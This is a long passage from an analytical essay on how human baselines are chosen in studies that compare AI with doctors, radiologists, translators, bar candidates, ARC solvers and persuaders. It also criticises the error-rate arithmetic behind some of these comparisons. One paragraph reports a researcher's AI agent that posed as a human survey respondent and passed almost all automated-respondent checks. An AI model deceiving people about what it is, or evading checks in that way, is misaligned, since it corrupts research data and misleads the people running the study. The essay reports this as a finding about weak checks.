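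The disease-based method implies about 105,000 deaths a year from misdiagnosis among hospital inpatients. Rodwin and colleagues' rate, which comes from reviews of hospital deaths, implies about 22,000 preventable deaths from errors of every kind. The estimates differ partly because a misdiagnosis can precede a death, or even contribute to it, without a reviewer concluding that the patient would probably have survived otherwise.

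Andrew Auerbach and colleagues (2024) found a still higher error rate, but they studied only patients who had died or gone to intensive care. Their sample was 2,428 general medical patients at 29 American academic hospitals. Reviewers found a diagnostic error in 23% of the cases and judged that an error had contributed to 6.6% of the 1,863 deaths. The 23% can help a hospital learn from its worst outcomes, but applying it to all inpatients would be a serious mistake.

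| Estimate | Rate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Makary and Daniel | 0.71% preventable deaths | Hospital admissions |
| Rodwin and colleagues | 3.1% preventable | Adult deaths in hospital |
| Singh and colleagues | 5.1% with a diagnostic error | US adults, per year |
| 2022 emergency review | 5.7% misdiagnosed | Emergency visits |
| Newman-Toker and colleagues | 11.1% missed, 4.4% seriously harmed | Cases of major vascular disease, infection or cancer |
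| Auerbach and colleagues | 23% with a diagnostic error | Medical inpatients who died or went to intensive care |

### Errors that leave no record

Researchers who defend the high estimates point out that many errors never reach the record. A doctor who overlooks a symptom will not write it down, and a patient who gets the right diagnosis from another clinic may never tell the first one. For this reason, Singh and colleagues thought the true rate could be well over 5%. They cited a telephone survey in which more than one in ten American adults reported a "diagnostic mishap".

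Official statistics miss most deaths from error. Death certificates from 1999 to 2019 gave a medical adverse event as the underlying cause of only 0.24% of deaths, according to AHRQ PSNet's *A recent two-fold increase in medical adverse event deaths among US inpatients* (2022). Autopsies also reveal unsuspected diseases. Shojania has estimated that about 5% of deaths in US hospitals involve a missed diagnosis that might have changed the outcome if caught. That would be about 35,000 deaths a year, and reviewers who have only the patient's notes would overlook many of them. Estimates of diagnostic harm also tend to leave out the harm from treating people for diseases they don't have. Newman-Toker and colleagues, for example, counted only missed and delayed diagnoses.

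This is a good argument that diagnostic errors are more common than records show. It is weaker support for the estimate of 250,000 preventable hospital deaths, because hidden errors would have to cause roughly ten times as many deaths as reviewers find. Shojania and Dixon-Woods also warn against adding together separate death tolls for each kind of error, because a patient who died after a missed diagnosis, a wrong drug and a late operation could be counted three times.

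### What the figures can say about AI

The US Government Accountability Office cited the 12 million figure in a 2022 report on machine learning for medical diagnosis. When the 795,000 estimate appeared, Medical Xpress (2023) listed "computer-based algorithms" that automate parts of diagnosis among the possible remedies. Citing the estimates is reasonable if the purpose is to show that diagnosis needs attention. Newman-Toker and colleagues found that five diseases account for 39% of the serious harms, which suggests where developers might start.

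Problems arise when a writer applies an error rate to a different denominator from the one it was measured against. *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning*, a 2025 paper on developing a medical AI system, takes an error rate of 5% to 20% from autopsies and expert opinion and multiplies it by 1.3 billion health care visits to get 65 million to 260 million diagnostic errors a year in the United States. But many visits are for vaccinations, repeat prescriptions or conditions the patient already knows about. Singh and colleagues' rate per visit would give about 32 million errors, about half the low end of that range.

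These national figures don't measure how often doctors err on a set of test cases. Suppose a doctor sees 10,000 patients, of whom 100 have a dangerous disease. The doctor misses the disease in 11 of them, and 4 of those 11 die or become disabled. The doctor has missed 11% of the dangerous diseases, which is 0.11% of all patients, and 0.04% of all patients have been seriously harmed. If researchers give the doctor 100 written cases chosen for their difficulty, the doctor might get 40 wrong. All four rates would be correct, but only the 40% could be compared with an AI system's error rate on the same cases.

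Health care can also fail a patient after someone has interpreted the evidence correctly. In the lung cancer study that Singh and colleagues used, 127 of 587 patients had a diagnostic error, meaning that nobody had acted within seven days of a documented warning sign, such as an abnormal chest X-ray. Software that read X-rays better than a radiologist would not have helped patients whose abnormality was already in the record, but a reminder to follow up the result might have.

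## How doctors are measured when AI is said to beat them

In 2025 Microsoft tested doctors and an AI system on difficult published cases, and reported that the system was right about 85% of the time and the doctors about 20%. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, a "diagnostic orchestrator" that makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. For example, one proposes diagnoses while another looks for evidence against them.

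The cases were 304 diagnostic puzzles that the New England Journal of Medicine published between 2017 and 2025. The journal picks such cases because they are difficult and instructive, and none of the patients was healthy. Each case began with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or the AI system then asked questions and ordered tests. Another language model supplied the results from the published case, or made up plausible ones if the case didn't include them.

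Microsoft recruited 21 doctors from the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They worked only on the 56 newest cases. Each doctor completed 36 of them on average, spending about 12 minutes per case. Their average accuracy was 19.9%, and the best doctor reached 41%.

The 85% comes from all 304 cases and from the most thorough version of the system, which combines several panels. A cheaper version reached 80%. The difference in cases doesn't give the system an advantage, because the AI systems tended to do slightly better on the 56 newest cases than on the full set.

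The grader was o3, the same OpenAI model that the orchestrator ran on, so the grading might have favoured the system. But when Microsoft's in-house physicians regraded 112 of the diagnoses, they disagreed with o3 on only five, and in four of those they thought its grades were too strict.

### Doctors without search or colleagues

Microsoft told the doctors not to use search engines, chatbots or any other outside resource. It wanted to measure the doctors' own ability, and the journal's cases are online, so a search could turn up the answer. Some search engines also now add AI summaries. These are good reasons to ban web searches but weaker ones for withholding textbooks and colleagues, a restriction that Nori et al. mention only among the study's limitations. The ban also affects doctors and language models differently, because a language model has already been trained on a great deal of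 medical literature.

The 20% therefore measures what generalists can work out from memory. In ordinary practice, a family doctor would look things up and then refer one of these patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether such a system should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team.

The study couldn't have shown that the system is more accurate than the best available care. It used only cases that doctors had eventually solved, so the best available care scores close to 100% on them. An AI system could reach the answers faster or more cheaply, but hardly more accurately.

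Letting the doctors search would probably not have closed much of the gap. In another 2025 study, Daniel McDuff and colleagues at Google gave 20 clinicians 302 cases from the same journal and asked for up to ten possible diagnoses. The clinicians' lists included the right diagnosis 36% of the time when they worked unaided and 44% when they could search. Microsoft's doctors had a harder task, because they had to gather the facts themselves and commit to one answer. But even if search had added the same 8 points, they would have scored under 30%. The system's lead over generalists working alone is probably real and large, but its lead over specialists, or over a generalist who can call one, is unknown.

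### Written cases

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) came closer to ordinary practice by letting doctors use Google and medical reference works. They gave 50 doctors, 24 of them still in training, an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could also use GPT-4. The cases had never been published, so the model could not have seen them in training.

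The median score was 74% for doctors without GPT-4, 76% for doctors with it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. Doctors earned points for listing plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, and sensible next steps, so the scores are not percentages of patients diagnosed correctly. A doctor who named the right disease but gave only half the reasons would lose points.

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of comparisons, with six experiments testing OpenAI's o1 series of models. It describes its baseline as "hundreds of physicians", but nearly all of these people were participants in earlier studies. The biggest group, 553 practitioners who estimated probabilities for five cases, came from a 2021 paper and included 61 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Only the experiment on emergency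 patients tested doctors and AI side by side, and it used two doctors.

Reusing old results saves money but limits what a comparison can show. On the six cases from Goh and colleagues' trial, o1-preview scored 97% and the doctors scored 74%. The adjusted difference of 20 points was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 41). The baseline included 25 doctors but only six cases, and adding doctors would not show whether the model happened to suit those six.

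In the most quoted comparison, o1-preview scored 89% and doctors scored 34% on five cases about managing a patient. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd objects that the scoring rewards long lists. One question about unexplained weight loss awards points for up to 22 items and deducts none for useless tests. A CT scan earns one point, the same as asking whether the patient can afford food. In another experiment, graders marked the model's plan "helpful" even though it proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease.

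The objection is sound, but it probably explains only part of the gap, because GPT-4 can also write long lists and scored just 42% on the same management cases. The scoring seems to matter more in an experiment on how well doctors and models write up their reasoning, where o1-preview got full marks on 78 of 80 write-ups and senior doctors on 28 of 80. Yet the researchers found no significant difference in how many dangerous, must-not-miss diagnoses each side had listed.

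*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reported "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment". When *Science* published the study in April 2026, the word "superhuman" no longer appeared in the title or conclusions, although the results had hardly changed. The new version also acknowledges that the cases in several of these tests were tidied up by clinicians or written for teaching, which may make AI look better than it is.

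### Volunteers on a public forum

In a well-known 2023 study, John Ayers and colleagues took 195 questions from Reddit, along with the replies volunteer doctors had posted there. They put the same questions to ChatGPT 3.5 and had health professionals rate both sets of answers. The raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, compared with 22% of the doctors'. They found 45% of ChatGPT's answers empathetic, compared with 5% of the doctors'.

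For *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, Collins (2024) downloaded the replies and found that the doctors had written 52 words on average and ChatGPT 211. One doctor told a person from a family of anti-vaxers, "See your general practitioner. They'll understand and will sort you out bro." That may be a reasonable thing to write to a stranger for free, but it is not evidence of how that doctor talks to patients.

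Like the physician Robert Wachter, Collins wants AI compared with real doctors rather than an ideal. That is right if the choice is between a chatbot and Reddit, as it is for many people with a question late at night. But a clinic that wants software to answer its patients' messages needs to compare it with its own staff's replies.

Readers' ratings also depend on who they think wrote the answer. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* repeated the Reddit comparison with a large online sample, and the chatbot's answers again received higher ratings. But participants rated an answer as more empathetic if they believed a doctor had written it, and gave the highest ratings to chatbot answers labelled as a doctor's.

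The result reversed when professionals answered difficult questions as part of their job. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared ChatGPT with physicians who advise other health professionals on complicated drug treatments. The physicians' answers were markedly better, and ChatGPT's were three to eight times as likely to contain factual errors. Current models would probably do better, but researchers have been slower to improve the human baselines. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, a 2026 study, rated GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro far above doctors, but the doctors' answers to its patient questions again came from Reddit.

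### Radiologists in a study and in the clinic

To get a human baseline for AI that reads scans, researchers usually ask radiologists to read a set of old images. The radiologists know that their mistakes won't harm a patient, and the set contains far more disease than they would see on a normal day. David Gur and colleagues tested whether reading under such conditions affects performance in *The "laboratory" effect* (2008). Nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had already read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. They were significantly less accurate than they had been in the clinic, and they differed more from one another.

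If this holds generally, studies that test radiologists in a laboratory exaggerate AI's advantage, because software doesn't get careless when nothing is at stake. But Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found something closer to the opposite when ten Australian readers each reread 200 of their own past cases. Overall scores were somewhat higher in the test than in the clinic, although sensitivity, the share of cancers detected, did not change significantly. Soh and colleagues note that two earlier studies with the contrary result had given readers extra images or computer assistance only in the clinic.

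The way Soh and colleagues chose their cases could also explain their result. They aimed for each set to contain ten cancers the reader had caught and ten the reader had missed. That fixes the clinical detection rate at about 50%, much lower than these experts' real rate. Readers would probably find some of the missed cancers on a second look even if test conditions made no difference. When five other readers read one of the sets twice, their median detection rate was 70% both times.

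A laboratory baseline may overstate or understate how well radiologists perform in the clinic, and the direction of the error may vary between studies. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by comparing the software with radiologists' original clinical readings.

### How many doctors, and how expert

In 2020 Myura Nagendran and colleagues reviewed 81 non-randomised studies that compared how well deep learning and clinicians read medical images. The median study had four experts in its human group. Only nine studies were prospective, meaning that researchers collected the cases as they arose, and only six took place in a real clinical setting. Yet 61 of the 81 abstracts claimed that the AI was at least as good as the clinicians.

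When four experts read thousands of scans, their average score can be precise, but it describes only those four people. If radiologists differ widely in skill, another four could easily have scored several points higher or lower.

A 2025 review by Hirotaka Takita and colleagues pooled 83 studies of diagnosis by language models. It found no significant difference in accuracy between the models and doctors overall. Experts were about 16 percentage points more accurate than the models, while non-experts were less than 1 point more accurate. The review covers studies only up to mid-2024, so its results for AI are out of date, but the gap between experts and non-experts still applies. Comparing an AI system with non-experts instead of experts would make it look about 15 points better.

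The small study *Artificial intelligence chatbot vs pathology faculty and residents* shows the same thing within one test. It tested an early version of ChatGPT and pathologists at different stages of training on questions from a hospital's treatment planning meetings.

| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| Faculty | 4.75 |
| ChatGPT | 4.10 |
| Trainees who had researched the questions | 3.50 |
| Unprepared trainees | 2.87 |

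ChatGPT beat the unprepared trainees by a statistically significant margin. The faculty scored higher than ChatGPT, but that gap was not significant, and the study concluded that their answers were "comparable". That conclusion is too generous to ChatGPT, because the study may have been too small to detect a real difference.

### A lead over well-chosen doctors

Defenders of AI can accept all these criticisms and reply that newer systems win even when the doctors are well chosen. The strongest current evidence for AI working alone is Brodeur and colleagues' experiment with emergency cases. They randomly selected patients who had come to a Boston teaching hospital over two weeks and been sick enough to be admitted, which left 76 cases after exclusions. OpenAI's o1 and two senior internal medicine doctors each read the same notes, exactly as the hospital had recorded them, and listed up to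 five possible diagnoses. Two other doctors scored the lists without being told which came from o1, and they could almost never tell.

| Information available | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse's assessment on arrival | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| After the emergency doctor's examination | 72% | 62% | 53% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 82% | 79% | 70% |

The figures show how often a list included the right diagnosis or something very close. The model's lead was significant at the first two stages, when doctors have the least information. At admission, it was ahead of the better doctor by only two patients out of 76.

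This is a much better human baseline than Reddit or a quiz answered from memory. The doctors were experienced, the cases were real, and o1 had the same information as the doctors. Newer models have since replaced o1, so AI probably performs better now than these results suggest.

The study compared o1 with only two doctors, neither of whom specialised in emergency medicine. It didn't score the doctors who had examined and treated these patients. Their assessments were in the notes that o1 read at the later stages, so part of its 82% may be their work. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey criticises the press release for saying that AI had outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions". The task was to offer a second opinion based on written notes. Brodeur and colleagues similarly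 say that emergency doctors mostly have to decide how urgent a case is and what to do immediately.

### Trials with real patients

The best human baseline in this research comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results of a trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. The AI assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

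| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The university's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", slightly overstates the result. Cancers that appear between screenings are the best sign of what screening missed, and the difference between 82 such cancers with AI support and 93 without it could easily be chance. The trial did meet its own standard for showing that AI support was not worse. That standard allowed up to 20% more of these cancers, and the data ruled out an increase of more than 18%.

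The higher detection rate also needs careful interpretation. Judging from the percentages, screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, while the number appearing later fell by only 11. Some of the extra 76 would presumably have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may help, but others might never have caused harm. Even so, few other trials compare AI-supported care with such a demanding version of normal practice.

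Evidence from primary care is less encouraging. In July 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, reported on nearly 40,000 visits in which some clinicians had an AI adviser. The adviser reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here*. The next step was to see whether patients did better.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a nearly identical tool in 16 Penda clinics. The clinicians were 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. About half had advice from GPT-4o inside their record system. Expert reviewers were more likely to approve of these officers' recorded diagnoses and treatment plans. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their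 patients, compared with 2.0% of the other officers' patients.

After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the AI group had an estimated reduction of about five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. There was little room for improvement, because most of these patients would have recovered anyway and Penda already audits its clinicians closely. The better ratings may partly reflect better note-taking, because the reviewers judged the officers' written notes.

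### AI alone, doctors alone, and doctors with AI

Both trials compared clinicians who had AI support with clinicians who didn't. Neither tested AI against doctors, though news reports often treat such results as a contest between the two. A third comparison, between doctors with AI and AI alone, shows whether the doctor's involvement improves the result. Three studies of written cases made all three comparisons.

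| Study | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDuff and colleagues, diagnosis | 44% | 52% | 59% |
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| A later GPT-4 trial, patient management | 34% | 41% | 42% |

(In McDuff and colleagues' study, the doctors without AI could search.)

The middle row shows that AI alone beat doctors by 18 points, that AI barely helped the doctors who used it, and that doctors with AI did 16 points worse than AI alone. These results bear on different decisions. A hospital deciding whether to buy a tool for its doctors needs to know how much the tool helps them, which in Goh and colleagues' trial was 2 points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. The 18-point gap would matter only if the hospital planned to let the software diagnose by itself.

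A tool can help with one task and not another. In the management trial, GPT-4 raised the scores of 92 doctors by 6.5 points (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and added about two minutes per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*.

Goh and colleagues found that doctors with GPT-4 did worse than GPT-4 alone, but as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the trial didn't test why. The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions, or they may have asked poor questions. GPT-4 also had human help in the "AI alone" condition. The researchers had refined the instructions they gave it, while the doctors wrote their own. Clinicians had also interviewed and examined every patient and summarised the findings before GPT-4 was given the cases.

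The Kenyan trial gives some evidence of the same problem in real clinics. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the system had raised a red alert, meaning it had classified the clinician's recorded plan as wrong or harmful. They rated 92% of the system's advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The clinicians followed the advice completely in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%, and the experts considered their response to it justified in 28%. In the reviewed visits, patients might have done better if the clinicians had followed the advice more often. But the sample includes only visits with a red alert, so it can't show how often the system failed to raise one when it should have.

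## When benchmarks report superhuman scores

Medical studies of AI recruit doctors, but on general AI benchmarks, "human level" has sometimes meant the score of a single person, or of a group that made the system look good. Other baselines have overstated what people can do. AI has since passed even corrected versions of several of these baselines.

### One person's score on ImageNet

In the yearly ImageNet competition, programs had to choose the right label for each photo from 1,000 categories, 118 of them kinds of dog. A program got five guesses per photo and was counted wrong only if all five missed.

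For *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), Russakovsky and colleagues tested two people. Andrej Karpathy, who had built the labelling website, practised on 500 photos, then labelled 1,500 and got 5.1% wrong. The second person practised on 100, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong, often because they hadn't noticed that the right category was on the list. Google's program got about 6% to 7% wrong on the same photos, which was worse than Karpathy but better than the second person.

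The 5.1% error rate became the figure for human performance. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), He, Zhang and colleagues reported an error rate of 4.94% and called it the first result to surpass human level on this task. They cautioned that it did not mean machines recognised objects better than people in general. Microsoft, their employer, announced that the system had "eclipsed the abilities of people" to classify ImageNet's objects.

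The difference of 0.16 points is about two photos in 1,500. With sampling error alone, Karpathy's true error rate could have been from about 4.0% to 6.2%, so the system had at best tied with one well-practised person. Google's program would have been "superhuman" a year earlier if the researchers had used only the second person as the baseline.

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) measured human accuracy again with five people. The researchers allowed one guess per photo, because five guesses make some distinctions trivial. For example, ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, so a program that recognizes a turtle can name all five. The researchers also accepted any correct label when a photo showed several objects. The five people trained for about two months, and during the test they could consult 100 example photos per category and a guide they had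 written. They labelled 1,000 photos from the original ImageNet and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, a newer set that four of the researchers had already collected by closely following the original method.

| | Original photos | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% |
| Best model of 2020 | 95.5% | 89.6% |

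By this measure, the models of early 2015 were 3 to 9 points behind these people. Even the best model of 2020 scored below three of them on the original photos and all five on the new ones.

This baseline has its own weaknesses. All five people co-wrote the study and helped decide which labels counted as correct. Three had seen the test photos at least six months earlier, although the other two also beat the best model. Few people would train for two months to label photos, so the scores are closer to the limit of human ability than to ordinary performance.

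Models have since caught up on the original photos. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reports that the best models scored above 97% under similar rules, and that nearly half of their supposed mistakes were correct. That implies a true accuracy of about 98.5%, higher than any of the five people scored. Some of the remaining mistakes would still look silly to a person. Nobody seems to have measured people against the new labels from Volkov and colleagues. But on hard photos where GPT-4o disagreed with their trained annotators, the annotators accepted its answer about half the time.

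### Translation judged one sentence at a time

In 2018 a Microsoft team announced that its system had reached "human parity" in translating Chinese news into English. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* defines parity as the absence of a statistically significant difference between ratings of human and machine translations. It points out that parity does not mean the machine is better. The definition makes parity easier to reach in a small study, because a real difference may not be statistically significant.

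The raters were bilingual crowd workers who saw one sentence at a time. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, gave the same translations to professional translators, who compared the human and machine versions as single sentences and as whole articles. Some judged how well each version conveyed the Chinese original, while others judged only the English. The table leaves out ties.

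| What the translators judged | Preferred the human version, single sentences | Preferred the human version, whole articles |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of meaning | 46% | 58% |
| Quality of the English | 62% | 69% |

Even professionals found no significant difference in how well the human and machine translations conveyed the meaning of single sentences, but they significantly preferred the human version of whole articles. The system translated each sentence separately, so an article could contradict itself without an obvious mistake in any one sentence. In one six-sentence article, the system gave the same app three different names.

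The professionals often disagreed with one another, and only four people judged each question. But the study shows that the parity claim depended on how the text was presented to the raters.

The result no longer holds for the best systems. At WMT, the yearly machine translation conference, annotators mark the errors in competing translations and in a human one. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) found that the human translation came first for five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but for none of three in 2024. That year, it came second of 15 from Japanese to Chinese and eighth of 15 from English to Spanish. Two human translations from English to German came sixth and ninth of 19.

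Some of these human translations were poor. The 2023 Chinese-to-English translation ranked twelfth of 16, and annotators found errors in 87% of its segments. The best systems now beat the translations organisers use as the standard, but an excellent translator with enough time might still do better.

### The bar exam's weaker candidates

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had scored in around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, the test American lawyers must pass to practise. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Eric Martínez, 2024) found that this percentile seemed to come from comparing GPT-4 with people who sat the exam in February. Many of them had failed in July and were trying again, so they scored lower than candidates in general.

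Martínez estimated how the same score would rank against other groups.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates | About 90th percentile | |
| July candidates | Below 69th | About 48th |
| First-time candidates | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| People who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

GPT-4's total score is the same in every row. Martínez reproduced its multiple-choice score but questioned how the essays were graded, so the last column is less certain. The bottom row is the fairest comparison for a claim about lawyers, since people who fail the exam cannot practise. GPT-4 is several generations old, and current models would almost certainly rank much higher against all four groups.

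### Trained people and untrained models

Unequal instructions can favour either side. In earlier experiments, Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested people and language models on sentences with nested clauses, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are…". To choose the right verb form, a reader has to remember which noun the verb belongs to. The models did worse than people on the hardest sentences, which seemed to show that they could not handle this kind of structure.

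But the people had received instructions and practised with feedback, while the models had received neither instructions nor practice. Andrew Lampinen (2024), in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?*, gave a large model a short prompt with a few examples. The model then did better than the people, even on sentences nested more deeply than those the people had faced. Lampinen also reanalysed the human results and found that people may have been no better than chance on the hardest sentences when they started.

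The fact that the model had read far more text than any person does not justify explaining the task to only one side when the question is whether both can do it. That difference would matter in a study of how efficiently each side learns language.

### Participants who use AI

Researchers often recruit people online for human baselines, and some of these participants now get their answers from a language model. In a 2025 study by Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero, about a third of participants from the recruitment site Prolific said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions. This figure depends on participants admitting that they used one, and the share is probably lower for tasks where a chatbot saves no effort.

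Also in 2025, Sean Westwood built an AI agent that filled in surveys while posing as a person. It passed 99.8% of the checks that researchers use to catch inattentive or automated respondents. The result shows that the usual checks are weak, but it doesn't measure how many respondents are fake.

Contamination of the human baseline usually makes AI's advantage look smaller. Suppose people would get 60% of questions right on their own and a model gets 90%. If a third of the people copy the model's answers, the human score rises to 70%, and the claimed advantage falls from 30 points to 20. On a task where the model is worse than people, copying would instead lower the human score.

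People willing to work without AI are also becoming harder to find. In February 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, reported that software developers were declining to join an experiment, or withholding some of their tasks from it, because they didn't want to do the work unaided. Those who still agree to take part may differ from other developers, so their scores may not represent the profession.

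### Puzzles that people found harder than expected

François Chollet published the ARC puzzles in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Organisers of a prize for solving the puzzles said that people easily scored 85%. An earlier experiment had found an average of about 84%, but it used only 40 puzzles, all from the easier of ARC's two public sets.

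In *H-ARC* (2024), Solim LeGris and colleagues tested 1,729 people on all 800 public puzzles. With up to three attempts per puzzle, people solved an average of 76% of the easier set and 64% of the harder one. Of the 800 puzzles, 790 were solved by at least one person, so nearly all were within human ability, but a typical person failed many of them.

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on a set of hidden ARC puzzles, and 88% when it used far more computing power. Only the higher score beat the assumed human baseline of 85%, and only narrowly. Both scores were well above the corrected baseline of 64%, although that figure came from people solving different puzzles.

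A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025 after its makers had tested more than 400 people. The average score was 60%, but the makers kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved, so they can say that humans can solve 100%. The two figures are compatible because if ten people each have a 60% chance of solving a puzzle, at least two of them will almost always succeed. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about 85%, well above the average person but below the group's 100%.

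### Human working time as a baseline

Many newer evaluations measure how long a task takes people instead of how many questions they get right. The best known is METR's "time horizon", which Kwa, West and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It mostly covers software tasks, and the method has four steps:

1. Pay people with relevant experience to do each task, and time them.
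2. Average the times of those who succeed, which gives the task's length.
3. Have an AI system attempt every task, and fit a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer.
4. Find the length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the system's time horizon.

In a simplified version of the curve, a system with time horizon *h* completes a task of length *t* with probability

1 / (1 + *t*/*h*).

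If *h* is 4 hours, the system succeeds on half of the tasks that take people 4 hours, 80% of those that take 1 hour, and 20% of those that take 16 hours. A 4-hour time horizon therefore does not mean that the system can reliably do half a day's work. The horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long they take the system.

The human times are uncertain. People succeeded in only about half of the attempts on the longer tasks, and leaving out the failures probably makes difficult tasks look shorter than they are, since some of the people who failed would have needed much more time. METR also had to estimate the length of 21 of the original 169 tasks, and in a 2026 update it estimated the length of most of the longest ones.

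Other errors make tasks look longer. The people METR hired were new to each task. When METR timed people on some real problems from its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A task that counts as a day's work for a newcomer might take an experienced employee an hour or two. Romero and colleagues also object that the scale depends on a very specific group of people.

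If all the human times were twice as long as they should be, every system's time horizon would also be twice as long, but the growth rate would be the same. METR originally found that time horizons doubled about every seven months, so this error would only shift the dates at which systems reached a given time horizon by about seven months. An error that grows with task length is worse because it also distorts the trend. This matters more as systems improve and their results depend on the longest tasks, where the human times are least reliable. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours.

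### Debaters and canvassers

Researchers can also avoid needing an answer key by measuring what people do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how much AI systems and people changed others' opinions in text conversations, and then how much money each could raise for charity.

The researchers made an unusual effort to recruit strong human competitors. They ran a tournament among 1,154 members of the public and invited the best tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and 19 professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The debaters helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

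The AI changed opinions more than any of the groups did. Forty-three of the debaters then returned for eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The researchers also tested a version of the AI that had to write short messages at a human pace.

| Who did the persuading | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Points behind full-speed AI |
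|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI at human pace | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| AI at full speed | 294 | Under 1 | |

The points are on a 100-point scale of agreement. The study's main analysis puts the debaters 4.6 points behind before coaching. At a human pace, the AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, so its advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Whether that makes the contest unfair depends on what the comparison is for. The full-speed result is more relevant to a campaign that sends text messages, because the campaign benefits from the AI's speed. The human-pace result is a better test of whether AI argues more skilfully.

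The rules may also have held people back. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, but this also prevented people from pasting in their own prepared answers. People could not type while waiting for a reply. Debaters and canvassers normally speak to their audiences, and the study did not test speech.

In the fundraising experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21p and one with a canvasser raised it by 7p. The canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 12p, so the headline claim that AI was "more than 3x" as effective is imprecise. However, the 15p difference between AI and the canvassers is well established.

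AI now exceeds any plausible human baseline for persuasion in text conversations between strangers, but the effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

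## What evidence a human baseline should rest on

The researchers who tested AI against debaters and canvassers recorded who their human competitors were, how they prepared and how fast they replied. Most AI evaluations have no human competitors. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, found a human baseline in 146 papers and none in 305.

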